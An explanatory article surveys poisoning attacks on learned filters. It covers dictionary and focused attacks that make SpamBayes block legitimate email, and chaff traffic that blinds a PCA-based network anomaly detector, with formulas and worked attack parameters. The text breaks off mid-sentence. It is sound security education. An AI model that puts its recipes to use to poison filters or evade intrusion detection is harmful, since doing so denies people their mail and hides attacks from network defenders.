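# Availability attacks that make learned filters unusable

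## What does an attack on a learned filter's availability do?

A learned filter is a program that separates harmful input from harmless input using rules it learns from examples instead of rules written by a programmer. Spam filters are the familiar case, and intrusion detection systems, which monitor a computer network for signs of a break-in, often work the same way. Engineers like learned filters because hand-written rules tend to miss new kinds of attack, whereas a filter that keeps learning can pick them up from fresh data. But some of that data comes from strangers, and a stranger can send data chosen to make the filter fail.

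An availability attack makes a learned filter err so often, usually by blocking what it should let through, that its users can no longer rely on it. Most attacks on filters instead try to get something past them.

### How outsiders get into the training data

In supervised learning every training example carries a label. For a spam filter the examples are old emails, and the label on each is either spam or ham, the usual word for legitimate email. People may add the labels by hand, or a test machine may supply them by showing what a suspicious file does when it runs. A training program then looks for the rule that best fits the labelled examples. Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2010), in *The security of machine learning*, give the standard formula:

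f* = argmin_f [ Σ ℓ(y, f(x)) + λρ(f) ]

Here x is an input such as an email, y is its label (1 for harmful, 0 for harmless) and f is a candidate rule. The function ℓ gives a penalty whenever the rule's answer differs from the label, and Σ adds up those penalties over all the training examples. The last term, ρ, penalises complicated rules so that the program does not just memorise its examples, and λ sets the weight of that penalty. The chosen rule, f*, has the lowest total. The sum does not depend on who wrote x, so an email from an attacker counts as much as one from the user's sister.

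Other filters learn from unlabelled data. A network anomaly detector, for example, builds a statistical model of traffic recorded over some period, then raises an alarm when later traffic departs from that model. Its owner assumes that the recorded traffic was clean, so anyone who can send traffic across the network during the recording can shift what the detector treats as normal.

Both kinds of filter become less accurate over time. A rule that fits last year's data is a good guide to next year's only if the two are similar, which statisticians call stationarity, and spam soon changes. Owners therefore retrain their filters periodically on old and new data together, or let them update continuously, which is called online learning. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) pointed out that because an online learner changes its predictions over time by design,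 an adversary has a chance to steer the change, and a slow push in the wrong direction may be hard to detect.

Poisoning means changing what a model learns by supplying or altering some of its training data. Careful labelling does little to prevent an availability attack, even though an attacker usually cannot choose the labels on the emails they write. Suppose the attacker sends a message that is plainly spam but also contains many everyday words. When someone correctly labels it "spam", the filter starts counting those everyday words as signs of spam.

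The attacker cannot be sure that the filter will train on the attack message. In their 2010 paper, Barreno and colleagues call this the main obstacle, but they think attackers can often overcome it because many systems train on all the mail they have. They also assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm. This assumption is deliberately generous, since security researchers prefer to overestimate an opponent. They leave open how much of the training data the attacker controls. An attacker who controlled all of it would leave the filter with almost nothing useful to learn, so the interesting cases are those in which the attacker controls much less.

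### What false positives cost

A false positive is harmless input that the filter treats as harmful, such as a legitimate message in the spam folder. A false negative is harmful input that the filter lets through, such as a spam message in the inbox. The example of an invented inbox shows why the two errors harm the user to very different degrees.

Priya, a hypothetical user, receives 100 emails a day, 40 of them ham and 60 spam. Her filter catches 57 of the spam messages and misfiles a ham message perhaps once a week. She deletes the three missed spam messages in a few seconds and never opens the spam folder, so she usually doesn't find out when she loses a real message.

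Then somebody poisons the filter. It still catches 57 spam messages a day, but it also blocks 16 of the 40 ham messages, so more than a fifth of the 73 messages that reach the spam folder each day are real. Priya has to look through all 73 to find those 16. She also reads the other 27 in her inbox, so she is back to looking at 100 messages a day, in two places. She may as well switch the filter off and look at the same 100 in one place.

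The attacker may want the user to turn the filter off. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Huang, Joseph and colleagues, 2011) argues that a user who loses many legitimate messages is likely to disable the filter, and will then see the spammer's advertisements. The paper doesn't measure whether people behave this way, but the arithmetic of Priya's inbox makes the prediction easy to believe. The paper also describes a business owner who has no interest in advertising and wants a competitor's filter to block orders from customers. That attacker benefits more if the victim leaves the filter on and never looks in the spam folder.

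Network intrusion detection systems have the same weakness. Barreno and colleagues warned in 2006 that an administrator may have to disable such a system if it starts to reject large numbers of legitimate web connections. The traffic it used to block can then get in.

An attacker who wants the owner to stop using a filter can let the owner notice that it is failing, as long as the owner does not work out why and repair it. An attacker trying to sneak a virus past the filter has less freedom, because the owner must go on trusting it.

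### Sorting the attacks

The 2006 paper introduced a classification of attacks along three axes. Its 2010 successor added examples about spam, and much later work adopted the classification.

*Influence* describes whether the attacker changes the training data. A causative attack, now usually called poisoning, does. An exploratory attack, more plainly called a test-time attack, leaves training alone and targets the finished filter, for instance by probing it or crafting inputs it gets wrong.

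*Security violation* describes the kind of harm an attack does. An integrity attack gets harmful input past the filter as a false negative. An availability attack stops the filter from serving its legitimate users. Both terms come from general computer security. "Integrity" can mislead newcomers because it refers to the safety of what the filter protects, not to the state of the filter itself, which an availability attack may also corrupt thoroughly.

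*Specificity* describes how many inputs the attacker cares about. An attack can range from targeted, which concerns one input or a narrow group, to indiscriminate, which concerns a broad class.

Two options on each axis make eight combinations. Barreno and colleagues give a spam example for every one:

| | Integrity | Availability |
|---|---|---|
| **Poisoning, targeted** | Train the filter to pass one particular spam message | Train the filter to block one particular legitimate message |
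| **Poisoning, indiscriminate** | Train the filter to pass any one of several spam messages | Train the filter to block normal email broadly |
| **Test-time, targeted** | Disguise one chosen spam message | Flood one chosen inbox with unwanted replies |
| **Test-time, indiscriminate** | Disguise any spam message at all | Flood any of several inboxes with unwanted replies |

Poisoning attacks on integrity are the least obvious of these. Suppose a spammer plans to send "What watch do you want? Really, buy it now!" A filter that only counts words cannot tell this from "Watch what you buy now! Do you really want it?", which uses the same set of words in another order. So the spammer first sends innocent-looking messages containing the advertisement's words and waits for the filter to learn that those words are harmless. The attack is targeted if the spammer has one advertisement to deliver, and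 indiscriminate if the spammer has many variants and needs only one to get through. Either way, the attack works only if the filter retrains before the campaign begins, and it may be difficult with words strongly tied to spam, such as "Viagra".

The most important category here is the broad blocking of normal email. It includes the dictionary attack, in which the attacker sends spam containing a very large vocabulary. The chaff attack on network monitors, which injects extra traffic to distort what a detector learns as normal, is harder to classify. Huang and colleagues classify it as an integrity attack because the attacker's purpose is to get a later attack past the detector.

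According to Huang and colleagues, the known real attacks on working spam filters tended to be test-time attacks on integrity, in which spammers disguised the tell-tale parts of a message or padded it with harmless text. Researchers developed the poisoning attacks in the paper, partly because the taxonomy included that type of attack.

The same researchers also model the contest as a game, which defines the axes more precisely. The defender chooses a learning procedure, H. The attacker chooses a procedure A(train) for tampering with the training data and a procedure A(eval) for tampering with the inputs to the finished filter. H then produces a rule f from the contaminated training data, and the last step compares f's answers with the true labels on the evaluation data. A test-time attack does not use A(train). The dictionary attack is close to the reverse case, because other people write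 the legitimate messages that the filter will later misjudge, and the attacker can influence the outcome only through training.

The influence axis therefore determines what the attacker can do, and the other two axes determine what counts as success. Barreno and colleagues measure success by the harm to the defender. They assign high harm to false positives in an availability attack and to false negatives in an integrity attack. The high harm applies to only a few inputs in a targeted attack and to a great many in an indiscriminate one.

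### Competing definitions of availability

The 2006 taxonomy by Barreno and colleagues has lasted better than its definition of "availability". They defined an availability attack as one that causes so many errors, both false negatives and false positives, that the system becomes "effectively unusable". They called it a broader class than integrity attacks. A targeted availability attack makes the system unusable for one person or service, while an indiscriminate one makes it unusable for everybody.

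By 2010 the definition had narrowed. Availability attacks now cause denial of service, "usually via false positives", and the explanation that follows covers only harmless inputs that the filter wrongly removes. The 2011 paper returned almost exactly to the 2006 wording, which included both kinds of error, but a few lines later it explained an availability violation as harmless input filtered out by mistake. Huang and colleagues seem not to have seen a conflict, and for spam there is hardly one, since false positives are what make a spam filter unusable. Their main addition was a third kind of violation, privacy, in which the attacker uses the filter's responses to learn confidential information.

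The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes its own taxonomy, AI 100-2, intended to standardize the field's vocabulary. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), defines an "availability breakdown" as deliberate interference that disrupts other people's "timely and reliable access" to a system's services. This definition doesn't require the system to make errors, so it covers energy-latency attacks, which feed a model inputs that make it run slowly and use more power. A filter under such an attack could judge every message correctly and still be useless because its answers arrive too late.

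The same document uses "availability" differently in its discussion of poisoning, where availability poisoning "typically" means indiscriminate degradation of a model on all inputs. Some of the attacks it lists maximise the error of a model that predicts numbers, such as a linear regression, which cannot produce false positives. The measure of success here is overall error, whether or not anybody would stop using the model.

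Some attacks also fall into different categories under the two vocabularies. Barreno and colleagues classify training a filter to block one particular legitimate email as a targeted availability attack, while Vassilev and colleagues treat targeted poisoning as an integrity violation, whether it causes false positives or false negatives. Vassilev and colleagues also list under availability an attack on detectors for industrial plants, in which false sensor signals during retraining leave the detector unable to detect real attacks later, although this is clearly an integrity attack under the 2010 definition.

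NIST (2026) released a draft of a new edition, SP 2400-102, on 9 November. It concentrates on attacks against agentic systems, meaning AI that carries out tasks by itself. Comments are open until 18 December, so for now the 2025 edition is the finished one.

These differences matter when measuring an attack. Before the poisoning, Priya's filter judged 97 of her 100 emails correctly on a normal day. Afterwards, it blocked 16 ham messages and got 81 right. If the attacker had instead made it pass 16 more spam messages and block no ham, it would also have got 81 right, and a researcher who reported only accuracy would call the two attacks equally strong. But the second attack would leave Priya with a mediocre filter that was still worth keeping. She would have to delete 19 spam messages a day from her inbox, but she would never have to open the spam folder, because all 41 messages the filter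 put there would be ones she didn't want.

From here on, an availability attack is one intended to stop a filter from serving its legitimate users. These attacks usually work by causing false positives, which is the main method against spam filters. False negatives can also work if there are so many that the filter is no longer worth running. A fall in test accuracy shows that an attack has damaged the model, but it is weaker evidence that users have lost their filter, because that depends on how large the fall is and which kind of error caused it.

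## How can email full of dictionary words make a spam filter useless?

The best-documented dictionary attack is against SpamBayes, a free spam filter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), Nelson, Barreno and colleagues trained the filter on a set of messages that included emails containing tens of thousands of ordinary words, correctly labeled as spam. When these emails made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate email. At that rate, someone who receives 40 legitimate emails a day would have to go looking for about 14 of them.

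The researchers chose SpamBayes because it relies only on machine learning, was already known to academics, and had been downloaded more than 700,000 times. Its arithmetic is simple enough to follow by hand, so a reader can work out which words an attacker can use against the user and which have scores that barely change.

### How SpamBayes scores an email

Filtering mail by its words became popular in 2002, when Graham's *A Plan for Spam* reported that a filter built on the spam probabilities of individual words missed fewer than 5 spam messages in 1,000 and blocked no ham. SpamBayes began as an attempt to build on that essay. It later adopted a different way of combining the words, which Robinson invented and described in *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem* in 2003.

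SpamBayes first splits each email into tokens. Most of these are words, but some come from the header, the block of sender, subject and routing information at the top of a message. For each token w it computes a raw score from the training mail:

p(w) = b(w) / (b(w) + g(w))

Here b(w) is the share of the training spam that contains w, and g(w) is the share of the training ham that contains it. A word that appears in 10% of spam and 40% of ham scores 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.4) = 0.2, which makes it mild evidence of ham. Robinson used shares instead of counts so that a word's score would not depend on whether the user receives more spam than ham.

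The raw score goes wrong for rare words. A word that has appeared in one spam message and no ham gets a score of 1, meaning certain spam, on the evidence of a single email. Robinson's remedy is to pull every score towards a neutral starting value:

f(w) = (s·x + n·p(w)) / (s + n)

In this formula, n is the number of training emails that contain w, x is the score for a word with no history, and s sets how strongly x counts. Robinson suggested starting with x = 0.5 and s = 1. SpamBayes uses x = 0.5 and s = 0.45, according to Peters (2003), one of its developers, in *Give up on experimental_ham_spam_imbalance_adjustment?* With those settings, a word that has appeared in one spam message and no ham scores 0.84 instead of 1.

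To judge a new email, SpamBayes takes the words in it whose scores lie furthest from 0.5, up to a maximum of 150. It ignores any word that scores between 0.4 and 0.6. Then it combines the rest by a method that the statistician R. A. Fisher devised for pooling the results of separate significance tests. If m is the number of words that remain, the formulas are:

H = 1 − χ²₂ₘ( −2 Σ ln f(w) )

S = 1 − χ²₂ₘ( −2 Σ ln (1 − f(w)) )

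I = (1 + H − S) / 2

The symbol χ²₂ₘ stands for the cumulative distribution function of the chi-squared distribution with 2m degrees of freedom. If the word scores were random numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1, the sum in the first formula would follow that distribution, so H is the probability that random numbers would produce a sum at least as large. Low word scores make the sum large. H therefore drops towards 0 when an email is full of words typical of ham, and S drops towards 0 when it is full of words typical of spam. (The letters are confusing, since a low H is a sign of ham.)

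The final score, I, is near 0 for clear ham and near 1 for clear spam. An email with strong evidence of both has H and S both close to 0, which puts I close to 0.5. Robinson considers a middling score correct for some emails, for example when someone forwards a spam message to a friend while discussing spam.

SpamBayes uses the score to label each email ham, spam or "unsure". In their experiments, Nelson and colleagues used what they describe as the default thresholds, so an email was ham if it scored up to 0.15, spam if it scored above 0.9, and unsure in between. *A TREC along the Spam Track with SpamBayes*, a 2005 paper by Meyer, a member of the development team, gives the lower default as 0.20. Using 0.15 instead of 0.20 labels a few more ham messages unsure, but the difference is probably small because most scores lie near 0, 0.5 or 1.

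Some email programs put messages that the filter marks as unsure in a separate folder, and others leave them in the inbox. Meyer reports that SpamBayes normally marks between 1% and 5% of mail as unsure, and that its users typically have no false positives because doubtful messages go to this small folder, which people are willing to check. If an attack fills this folder, that benefit disappears. Nelson and colleagues therefore consider ham marked unsure nearly as bad for the user as ham marked spam.

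### What the attacker is allowed to do

The attack depends on the attacker being able to send emails that the victim will later use for training, which Nelson and colleagues call the contamination assumption. They also assume that the attacker can write anything in the body of an email but cannot freely choose the header, and that the victim always trains on the attack emails as spam. This last assumption holds even for a user who labels every message by hand.

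In their main scenario, an organisation filters mail for many people and retrains the filter every week or so on everything they receive, so any email the attacker sends becomes training data. The researchers assume that nobody inspects the training mail and removes the attack. Barreno (2008) argues in *Evaluating the Security of Machine Learning Algorithms*, a thesis that covers the same attacks, that few users would have any idea whether a particular spam message might damage their filter.

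Meyer says that the SpamBayes developers advised people to train only on the filter's mistakes and on unsure messages, rather than on everything, and that this had worked better in tests. A user who follows this advice will train the filter on a dictionary email only if the filter fails to recognise it as spam. The filter might well miss the first one, because the email contains many strong ham words as well as strong spam words and so may score near 0.5. After a few rounds of training, the filter would probably label the next ones as spam, and the user would stop adding them to the training set. Nelson and colleagues think an attacker could design emails that the current filter misjudges, but they did not test this, so their results apply only to people who train on everything.

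### Why rare words are the weak point

Suppose a training set contains 5,000 ham and 5,000 spam messages. An attacker adds 101 emails, which is 1% of the new total, and each contains every word in the dictionary. The formulas above, with SpamBayes's own settings, give these scores:

| Training emails containing the word before the attack | Score before | After 1 attack email | After 101 attack emails |
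|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.998 |
| 1 ham, no spam | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| 10 ham, no spam | 0.02 | 0.11 | 0.91 |
| 100 ham, no spam | 0.002 | 0.01 | 0.50 |
| 2,000 ham, 500 spam | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.23 |

The word in the third row starts as strong evidence of ham. After the attack, it appears in 101 of 5,101 spam messages, or about 2%, but in only 0.2% of the ham. Its raw score becomes 0.0198 / 0.0218, or 0.91 after smoothing. For the common word in the last row, the attack raises the share of spam containing it from 10% to 11.8%, a small change compared with the 40% of ham messages that contain it.

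Any dictionary word that appears in less than about 2% of the user's ham ends up scoring above 0.5, whatever it scored before. A word in exactly 100 ham messages ends up scoring almost 0.5, so SpamBayes ignores it. This still helps the attacker, because the word no longer counts as evidence that an email is ham.

Common words such as "the" and "is" help little in telling ham from spam. The informative words tend to be specific to a person's work and friends, and most of these are rare. Smoothing was meant to keep one email from permanently setting a word's score, but it does little to protect these rare words because its weight of 0.45 is less than the weight of a single message.

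The developers knew how sensitive such scores could be. In his 2003 message, Peters imagined a user who had trained on 30,000 ham messages but only 100 spam. The word "fudge" had appeared in 100 of the ham and none of the spam, so it scored 0.002. One spam message containing "fudge" would raise the word's score to 0.75. Peters was discussing lopsided training data, not an attack, but his example suggests that an attacker would need fewer emails against someone who has trained on very little spam, because each attack email would make up a larger share of that spam.

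Nonsense words don't help the attacker. Peters (2003) explained in *Back to language issue (long)* that a word absent from the training mail scores 0.5, so gibberish has no effect on an email's score. Training the filter on spam that contains gibberish gives those words high spam scores, but the victim's legitimate email doesn't contain them. The attacker needs words that are rare in the training mail but will appear in future legitimate email.

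To see how these changes combine, suppose a short email has ten words that count, six like the word in the third row of the table and four like the common word in the last row. Before the attack its score rounds to 0.00, so it is clearly ham. Afterwards H is 0.88 and S is 0.06, which gives a score of 0.91 and the label "spam". With five words of each sort, it would score 0.79 after the attack and be labeled "unsure". In both cases the common words still count as evidence of ham, but not enough for the filter to label the email ham.

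The limit of 150 words makes this worse in a long email. A poisoned word at 0.91 is further from 0.5 than a common word at 0.23, so SpamBayes selects the poisoned words first and may leave out the common ones altogether.

### Why the ideal attack email contains every word

Nelson and colleagues also asked what the best possible attack email would be. Let **a** be the attack email and **m** the next legitimate email the victim receives. The attacker doesn't know **m**, but may have some idea of which words it will contain, which the researchers represent as a list of probabilities, **p**. The attacker's problem is then:

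max over **a** of E[ I_a(**m**) ], with **m** drawn from **p**

The attacker chooses the email that, once the filter has trained on it, will make the next legitimate message look as much like spam as possible, on average.

Adding a word to an attack email does not change the score of any other word, because each score depends only on how many emails contain that word and on the total numbers of ham and spam. According to the researchers, raising a word's score also never lowers the score of an email that contains it. If both are true, extra words can only help the attack, so an attacker who knows nothing about the victim's mail should include every possible word. Nobody can write such an email, since the possible words include every name, typing error and web address, but a dictionary of the victim's language is a reasonable substitute.

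The first observation follows directly from the formulas. The second requires every word in an email to count towards the email's score, but SpamBayes ignores words whose own scores are close to 0.5. For example, suppose only two words in an email count, with scores of 0.10 and 0.39, and the email scores 0.14. If an attack raises the second word's score to 0.50, SpamBayes ignores that word and the email's score falls to 0.10, which makes the email look slightly more like ham.

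There is also an unstated assumption that including a word in an attack email raises that word's score. It almost always does, except when the training set holds vastly more spam than ham. With 10,000 spam messages and 100 ham, a word that has appeared in one ham message scores about 0.16. One attack email containing the word lowers its score to 0.10, because the extra appearance weakens the pull towards 0.5 and one spam message in 10,000 adds too little to offset that.

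These exceptions mean the attack is not always optimal against the real program, but they are unlikely to protect the filter. Most of the experiments used equal amounts of ham and spam, and few real emails have only two words that count.

A more practical limitation is that the calculation assumes an attack email can be any length. An attacker who could include only 5,000 words would have to choose between rare words, whose scores change the most, and more common words, which are more likely to appear in the victim's next email. Nelson and colleagues left that problem for later work.

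### The experiments

The researchers used the TREC 2005 spam corpus, a public collection of 39,399 legitimate and 52,790 spam messages. It builds on emails from the energy company Enron that became public as court evidence. They sampled inboxes of 10,000 messages, half of them spam, and tested the filter by ten-fold cross-validation. They divided each inbox into ten parts, trained the filter on nine and tested it on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested it on every part. The attack emails made up between 0.1% and 10% of the training set.

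They compared three attacks:

- The Aspell attack used all 98,568 words in the dictionary of a free spelling checker.
- The Usenet attack used the 90,000 most frequent words from Usenet, an old network of online discussion groups.
- The optimal attack simulated an email containing every possible token.

The optimal attack quickly made the filter label all ham as spam. The Usenet attack did much more damage than the Aspell attack, despite using a shorter word list, because newsgroup posts contain slang and misspellings, as email does. The Usenet attack made the filter misclassify 36% of ham when attack emails were 1% of the training messages. The paper does not specify whether the 36% includes ham marked unsure, but it probably does, given how the researchers regard that label.

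The attacks made the filter misclassify ham, but none had much effect on how it classified the spam in the test set. Nelson and colleagues concluded that at 1% most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter. They did not survey users, but 36% is far above the 1% to 5% of unsure mail that Meyer considered normal.

Barreno's thesis reports the same 36% and adds that the size of the training set and the proportion of spam in it made little difference. Its tests covered inboxes of 2,000 and 10,000 messages that were 50% to 90% spam.

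*Availability Attack Case Study* (2019), a book chapter on these experiments, says that SpamBayes shares its learning method with BogoFilter, SpamAssassin's learning component and the filter in the Thunderbird email program. It says these filters differ mainly in how they split an email into tokens, but it reports results only for SpamBayes. SpamAssassin combines its learned score with other evidence, so the same poisoning would probably do less harm there.

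### How small is 1%?

The attack emails were few but very long. With 204 emails, or 2% of the training messages, the Usenet attack contained 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original mail combined, and the Aspell attack contained 7 times as many. Nelson and colleagues report these figures but argue that the number of messages is more visible than the number of tokens. They admit that an attack with fewer tokens would probably be harder to detect.

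Their figures imply that an ordinary email in the collection had about 290 tokens, so an Aspell email was some 340 times as long. Even when Aspell emails made up 1% of the messages, they contained about three and a half times as many tokens as all the other mail combined. Length matters because SpamBayes counts each word in an email once, so an Aspell email changes the scores of 98,568 words, compared with a few hundred for a normal spam message.

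The obvious defense is to refuse to train on huge emails. The attacker could then split the dictionary into smaller pieces, but because of the scoring formula, this requires many more emails. For example, 101 full-length attack emails push the score of the word that appears in 10 of 5,000 ham messages up to 0.91. If the attacker instead cuts the dictionary into 20 pieces of about 5,000 words and sends each piece 101 times, the word reaches 0.88, but the attack takes 2,020 emails and makes up 17% of the training set.

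The attack on this word fails if each piece is the size of an ordinary email. There would be 340 pieces and more than 34,000 messages, but the word's score would reach only 0.56, which SpamBayes ignores. Sending more copies would not help, because every new email adds to the total amount of spam while only one in 340 contains the word. The word's score can therefore never pass 0.60. Only the rarest words would still become strong evidence of spam.

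The 1% figure therefore depends on the victim accepting and learning from emails as long as a book. An attacker facing a size limit would do better to choose words carefully than to split up a whole dictionary, and the Usenet result suggests that choosing words well helps a lot. These experiments did not measure how much such an attacker could achieve with emails of normal length.

### Blocking one particular email

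An attacker who knows roughly what a message will say can target it without sending a whole dictionary. Nelson and colleagues call this targeted version of the dictionary attack a focused attack. In their example, a contractor who wants to stop a client from receiving a competitor's bid sends the client spam containing the names of the rival company, its products and its employees, along with phrases common in bids. Names are especially useful because they are rare in most people's mail and often missing from dictionaries.

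The attacker now knows which entries in **p** are 1 and which are 0. An email with every possible word would still be an optimal attack, but one with only the words of the target message works equally well and is far shorter.

The researchers tested this attack on 20 randomly chosen ham messages, using inboxes of 5,000 messages, half of them spam. Each attack email carried the header of a real spam message. To imitate incomplete knowledge, they gave the attacker a fixed chance of guessing each word in the target. With a 30% chance per word and 300 attack emails, the label changed for 60% of the targets. (The paper describes 300 emails as 16% of the original training set, but 300 out of 5,000 is 6%.) In another test, with a 50% chance per word and 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

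Barreno's thesis reports much stronger results from a revised version of the experiment. The attacker knew a set share of the words in every target, rather than guessing each word by chance, and each result averaged 200 runs. When the attacker knew half the words, 300 attack emails changed the label of every target, 75% to spam and the rest to unsure. With 100 attack emails, the filter misclassified nearly 100% of the targets, compared with 32% in the earlier paper.

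The new way of choosing words hardly seems enough to explain that gap. In a 200-word email, an attacker with a 50% chance of knowing each word will know between 86 and 114 of them about 95% of the time, which is close to half. Barreno also gives the inbox size as 5,000 messages in one place and 10,000 in another. Both versions show that partial knowledge can be enough to block a message, but their results differ too much to establish how many emails it takes.

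Barreno and the earlier paper report the same effect on individual words. Words in the attack emails get much higher spam scores, while other words in the target email get slightly lower ones, because each attack email adds to the total amount of spam without containing them. The increases are much larger than the decreases, so an attacker can guess many words wrongly and still succeed.

The client in the example would have little reason to suspect anything. The attack emails can be as short as normal spam, and since they target one message, most other mail should arrive as usual. The attack is also difficult to stop with Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), a defence that discards training emails if they make the filter noticeably worse, because the only email affected may not have arrived yet.

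## How does chaff traffic blind a network anomaly detector?

Dictionary emails work because somebody labels them as spam. Many network monitors learn without labels, so an attacker only has to send traffic while the monitor is recording. *Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) describes the classic example, a detector designed for internet providers that looks for sudden surges in the traffic of large networks. One cause of such surges is a denial-of-service attack, which floods a victim with more traffic than it can handle.

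Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, and Intel worked out how to hide a denial-of-service attack from this detector by sending chaff beforehand. *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2008) gave early results in a two-page abstract. A longer paper, *Antidote* (Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues, 2009), added a more robust detector as a defence. Most of the detail below comes from Nelson's 2010 thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*.

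### What the detector learns

A backbone network joins a small number of large sites where customers connect. All the traffic that enters at one site and leaves at another makes up a flow, so a network with 12 sites has 144 flows, counting those that enter and leave at the same site. Operators would like to watch every flow, but measuring flows takes a lot of resources. Links are easier to measure because routers already count the bytes that cross each one. However, a link carries many flows at once, and Lakhina and colleagues show examples in which a sharp spike in one flow is barely visible on the links that carry it.

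Their detector therefore looks at all the links together. Let X be a table with one row for each time slot and one column for each link. Each row is then a point in a space with as many dimensions as there are links. The detector subtracts each link's average and applies principal component analysis (PCA), a standard method for finding the directions in which data vary most. The first component is the direction of greatest spread:

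v₁ = argmax over ‖v‖ = 1 of ‖Xv‖²

Each later component is the direction of greatest remaining spread at right angles to all the earlier ones. Traffic on different links tends to rise and fall together over the day and the week, so a few components describe most of it. Lakhina and colleagues found that three or four components captured the vast majority of the variation in networks with more than 40 links. They kept four, and the normal subspace consists of all the traffic patterns that combinations of these four can produce.

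To judge a new measurement x, the detector removes everything that the normal subspace can explain:

r = (I − VVᵀ)(x − c)

alarm if ‖r‖² > Q

Here c is the average traffic during training, V holds the chosen components as its columns, and I is the identity matrix. The vector r is the residual, the part of the traffic that does not fit the usual patterns. A formula from industrial process control sets the threshold Q from the variances of the components left out of V. If traffic is normally distributed, the operator can use the formula to choose the false alarm rate, for example one in 1,000 slots.

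Lakhina and colleagues tested the detector on two weeks of traffic from the provider Sprint's European network and one week from Abilene, a research network for American universities. They listed the large surges using a separate analysis of the flows. The detector caught 21 of the 26 surges and raised 11 false alarms in about 3,000 normal slots. Some of these apparent errors may have come from the list, since the method used to compile it also made mistakes.

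### How added variance turns the subspace

PCA ranks directions by variance alone, regardless of whether a customer or an attacker caused it. Lakhina and colleagues noted that surges are harder to detect in flows that already vary a lot, because the normal subspace tends to align with those flows. They meant this as a limitation of the method, but an attacker can create the same condition in almost any flow by sending extra traffic along it at irregular times.

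A hypothetical network with two flows illustrates the effect. Each flow has its own link, and the two vary independently. The main flow has a variance of 100, so it typically differs from its average by about 10 units. The target flow, which the attacker plans to use, has a variance of 9, so it typically differs from its average by about 3 units. The detector keeps one component.

On clean data, the first component points along the main flow, so the whole target flow falls in the residual. A threshold that allows one false alarm per 1,000 slots lies about 10 units from the average, so an attack that adds 60 units to the target flow sets off the alarm.

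Now suppose that during the training week the attacker sends 30 units of chaff along the target flow in a randomly chosen fifth of the time slots. This adds a variance of

30² × 0.2 × 0.8 = 144

which brings the target flow to 153, well above the main flow's 100. The first component turns to point along the target flow:

| | Clean training data | Training data with chaff |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the main flow | 100 | 100 |
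| Variance of the target flow | 9 | 153 |
| First component points along | Main flow | Target flow |
| Distance from average that triggers an alarm | About 10 | About 33 |
| Residual from a 60-unit attack on the target flow | About 60 | Almost none |
| Residual from a 60-unit attack on the main flow | Almost none | About 60 |

After the training week, the attacker stops the chaff and floods the target flow with 60 units. The detector treats a large swing on that flow as normal, so the attack leaves almost no residual.

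The last row of the table shows that the detector had a blind spot before anyone poisoned it. An attack along the main flow would have gone unnoticed, and the chaff only moved the blind spot to where the attacker wanted it. Nelson found natural blind spots in the Abilene data. Even with clean training data, adding traffic to either of two flows between Chicago and Los Angeles barely changed the residual. For 99% of flows, however, each added unit of traffic typically raised the residual by at least one unit, so an attacker without chaff would have needed a route that happened to be a blind spot.

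The effect depends on how uneven the chaff is. In the example, it averages only 6 units per slot. Sending 6 units in every slot would add no variance, while sending 60 units in a tenth of the slots and none in the rest would add 324. An attacker can therefore add a lot of variance with a modest total volume by sending it in bursts.

In the two-flow network, the change is also sudden. The first component keeps its original direction when the bursts are 23 units and changes direction completely at 24. In a real network, flows share links and vary together, so the detector's subspace turns gradually as the chaff increases.

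Keeping more components could let the detector include both flows in its normal subspace, but an attack along the target flow would still leave no residual, because that flow would still be in the subspace. Rubinstein and colleagues tried keeping more components on the real detector, and their 2008 abstract reports that it was ineffective against the attacks.

### How much the attacker knows

Nelson assumes that the attacker controls the traffic entering the network at one site, either by taking over customers' computers or by breaking into a router. The attacker can add traffic but cannot delay or remove anyone else's, and cannot falsify the routers' reports. The harm depends on how well the attacker times the chaff.

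An *uninformed* attacker knows nothing about the current traffic. In each slot, the attacker effectively tosses a coin to decide whether to send a fixed amount of chaff, θ.

A *locally informed* attacker can see how much traffic is entering at the compromised site. The amount of chaff in time slot t is then

a(t) = (max{0, x(t) − α})^θ

where x(t) is the traffic on the entry link and α is usually its average. This attacker sends nothing when traffic is below average, and more and more as it rises above. The researchers call the scheme "Add-More-If-Bigger". It makes busy periods busier, which adds more variance than the same chaff sent at random. In the two-flow example, if the attacker sent the 30-unit bursts during the target flow's busiest fifth of slots, that flow's variance would reach about 203 instead of 153.

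A *globally informed* attacker knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic, and can add chaff anywhere. Nobody has such powers. Nelson included this attacker to find out how much damage chaff could do at most. The ideal choice would be the chaff that allows the largest undetected attack, but that problem is hard to solve exactly, so Nelson replaced it with a simpler one:

max over A of ‖(X + A)R_q‖², with total chaff at most θ

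The nonnegative table A gives the chaff on each link in each time slot, and R_q marks the links that the target flow crosses. The attacker makes the combined traffic on those links vary as much as the chaff budget allows. The simplification assumes that all components in the normal subspace have equal variance. Real traffic doesn't meet this assumption, so the solution is only approximately optimal.

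The solution puts all the chaff on the target flow's own links, even though the network's biggest flows have the most influence on the components and the attacker could add chaff to one of them, then attack along a smaller flow that shares some of its links. This hurts the defender because an attacker who controls a single site already sends chaff along the right route and only needs to time it better.

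### The Abilene experiments

Nelson tested the schemes on 2004 traffic from Abilene. The network had 12 sites, and the data recorded traffic volume on 54 links every five minutes, or 2,016 times a week. The main experiments trained the detector on one week in August and tested it on the next. Nelson picked these two weeks because the detector missed the fewest attacks in them, so the results show how chaff affects a detector that is working well.

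To simulate an attack, Nelson replaced one flow's traffic in one slot with a volume 1.5 times the cutoff that Lakhina and colleagues had used for a serious surge on Abilene. Repeating this for every flow and slot gave about 290,000 simulated attacks. Nelson acknowledges that using a single size for all of them is crude, since a volume that is enormous for one flow may be unremarkable for another. This limitation matters less when comparing the detector before and after poisoning.

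With clean training data, the detector missed 3.67% of the attacks. When chaff raised the average traffic on the target flow's links by 10%, it missed far more:

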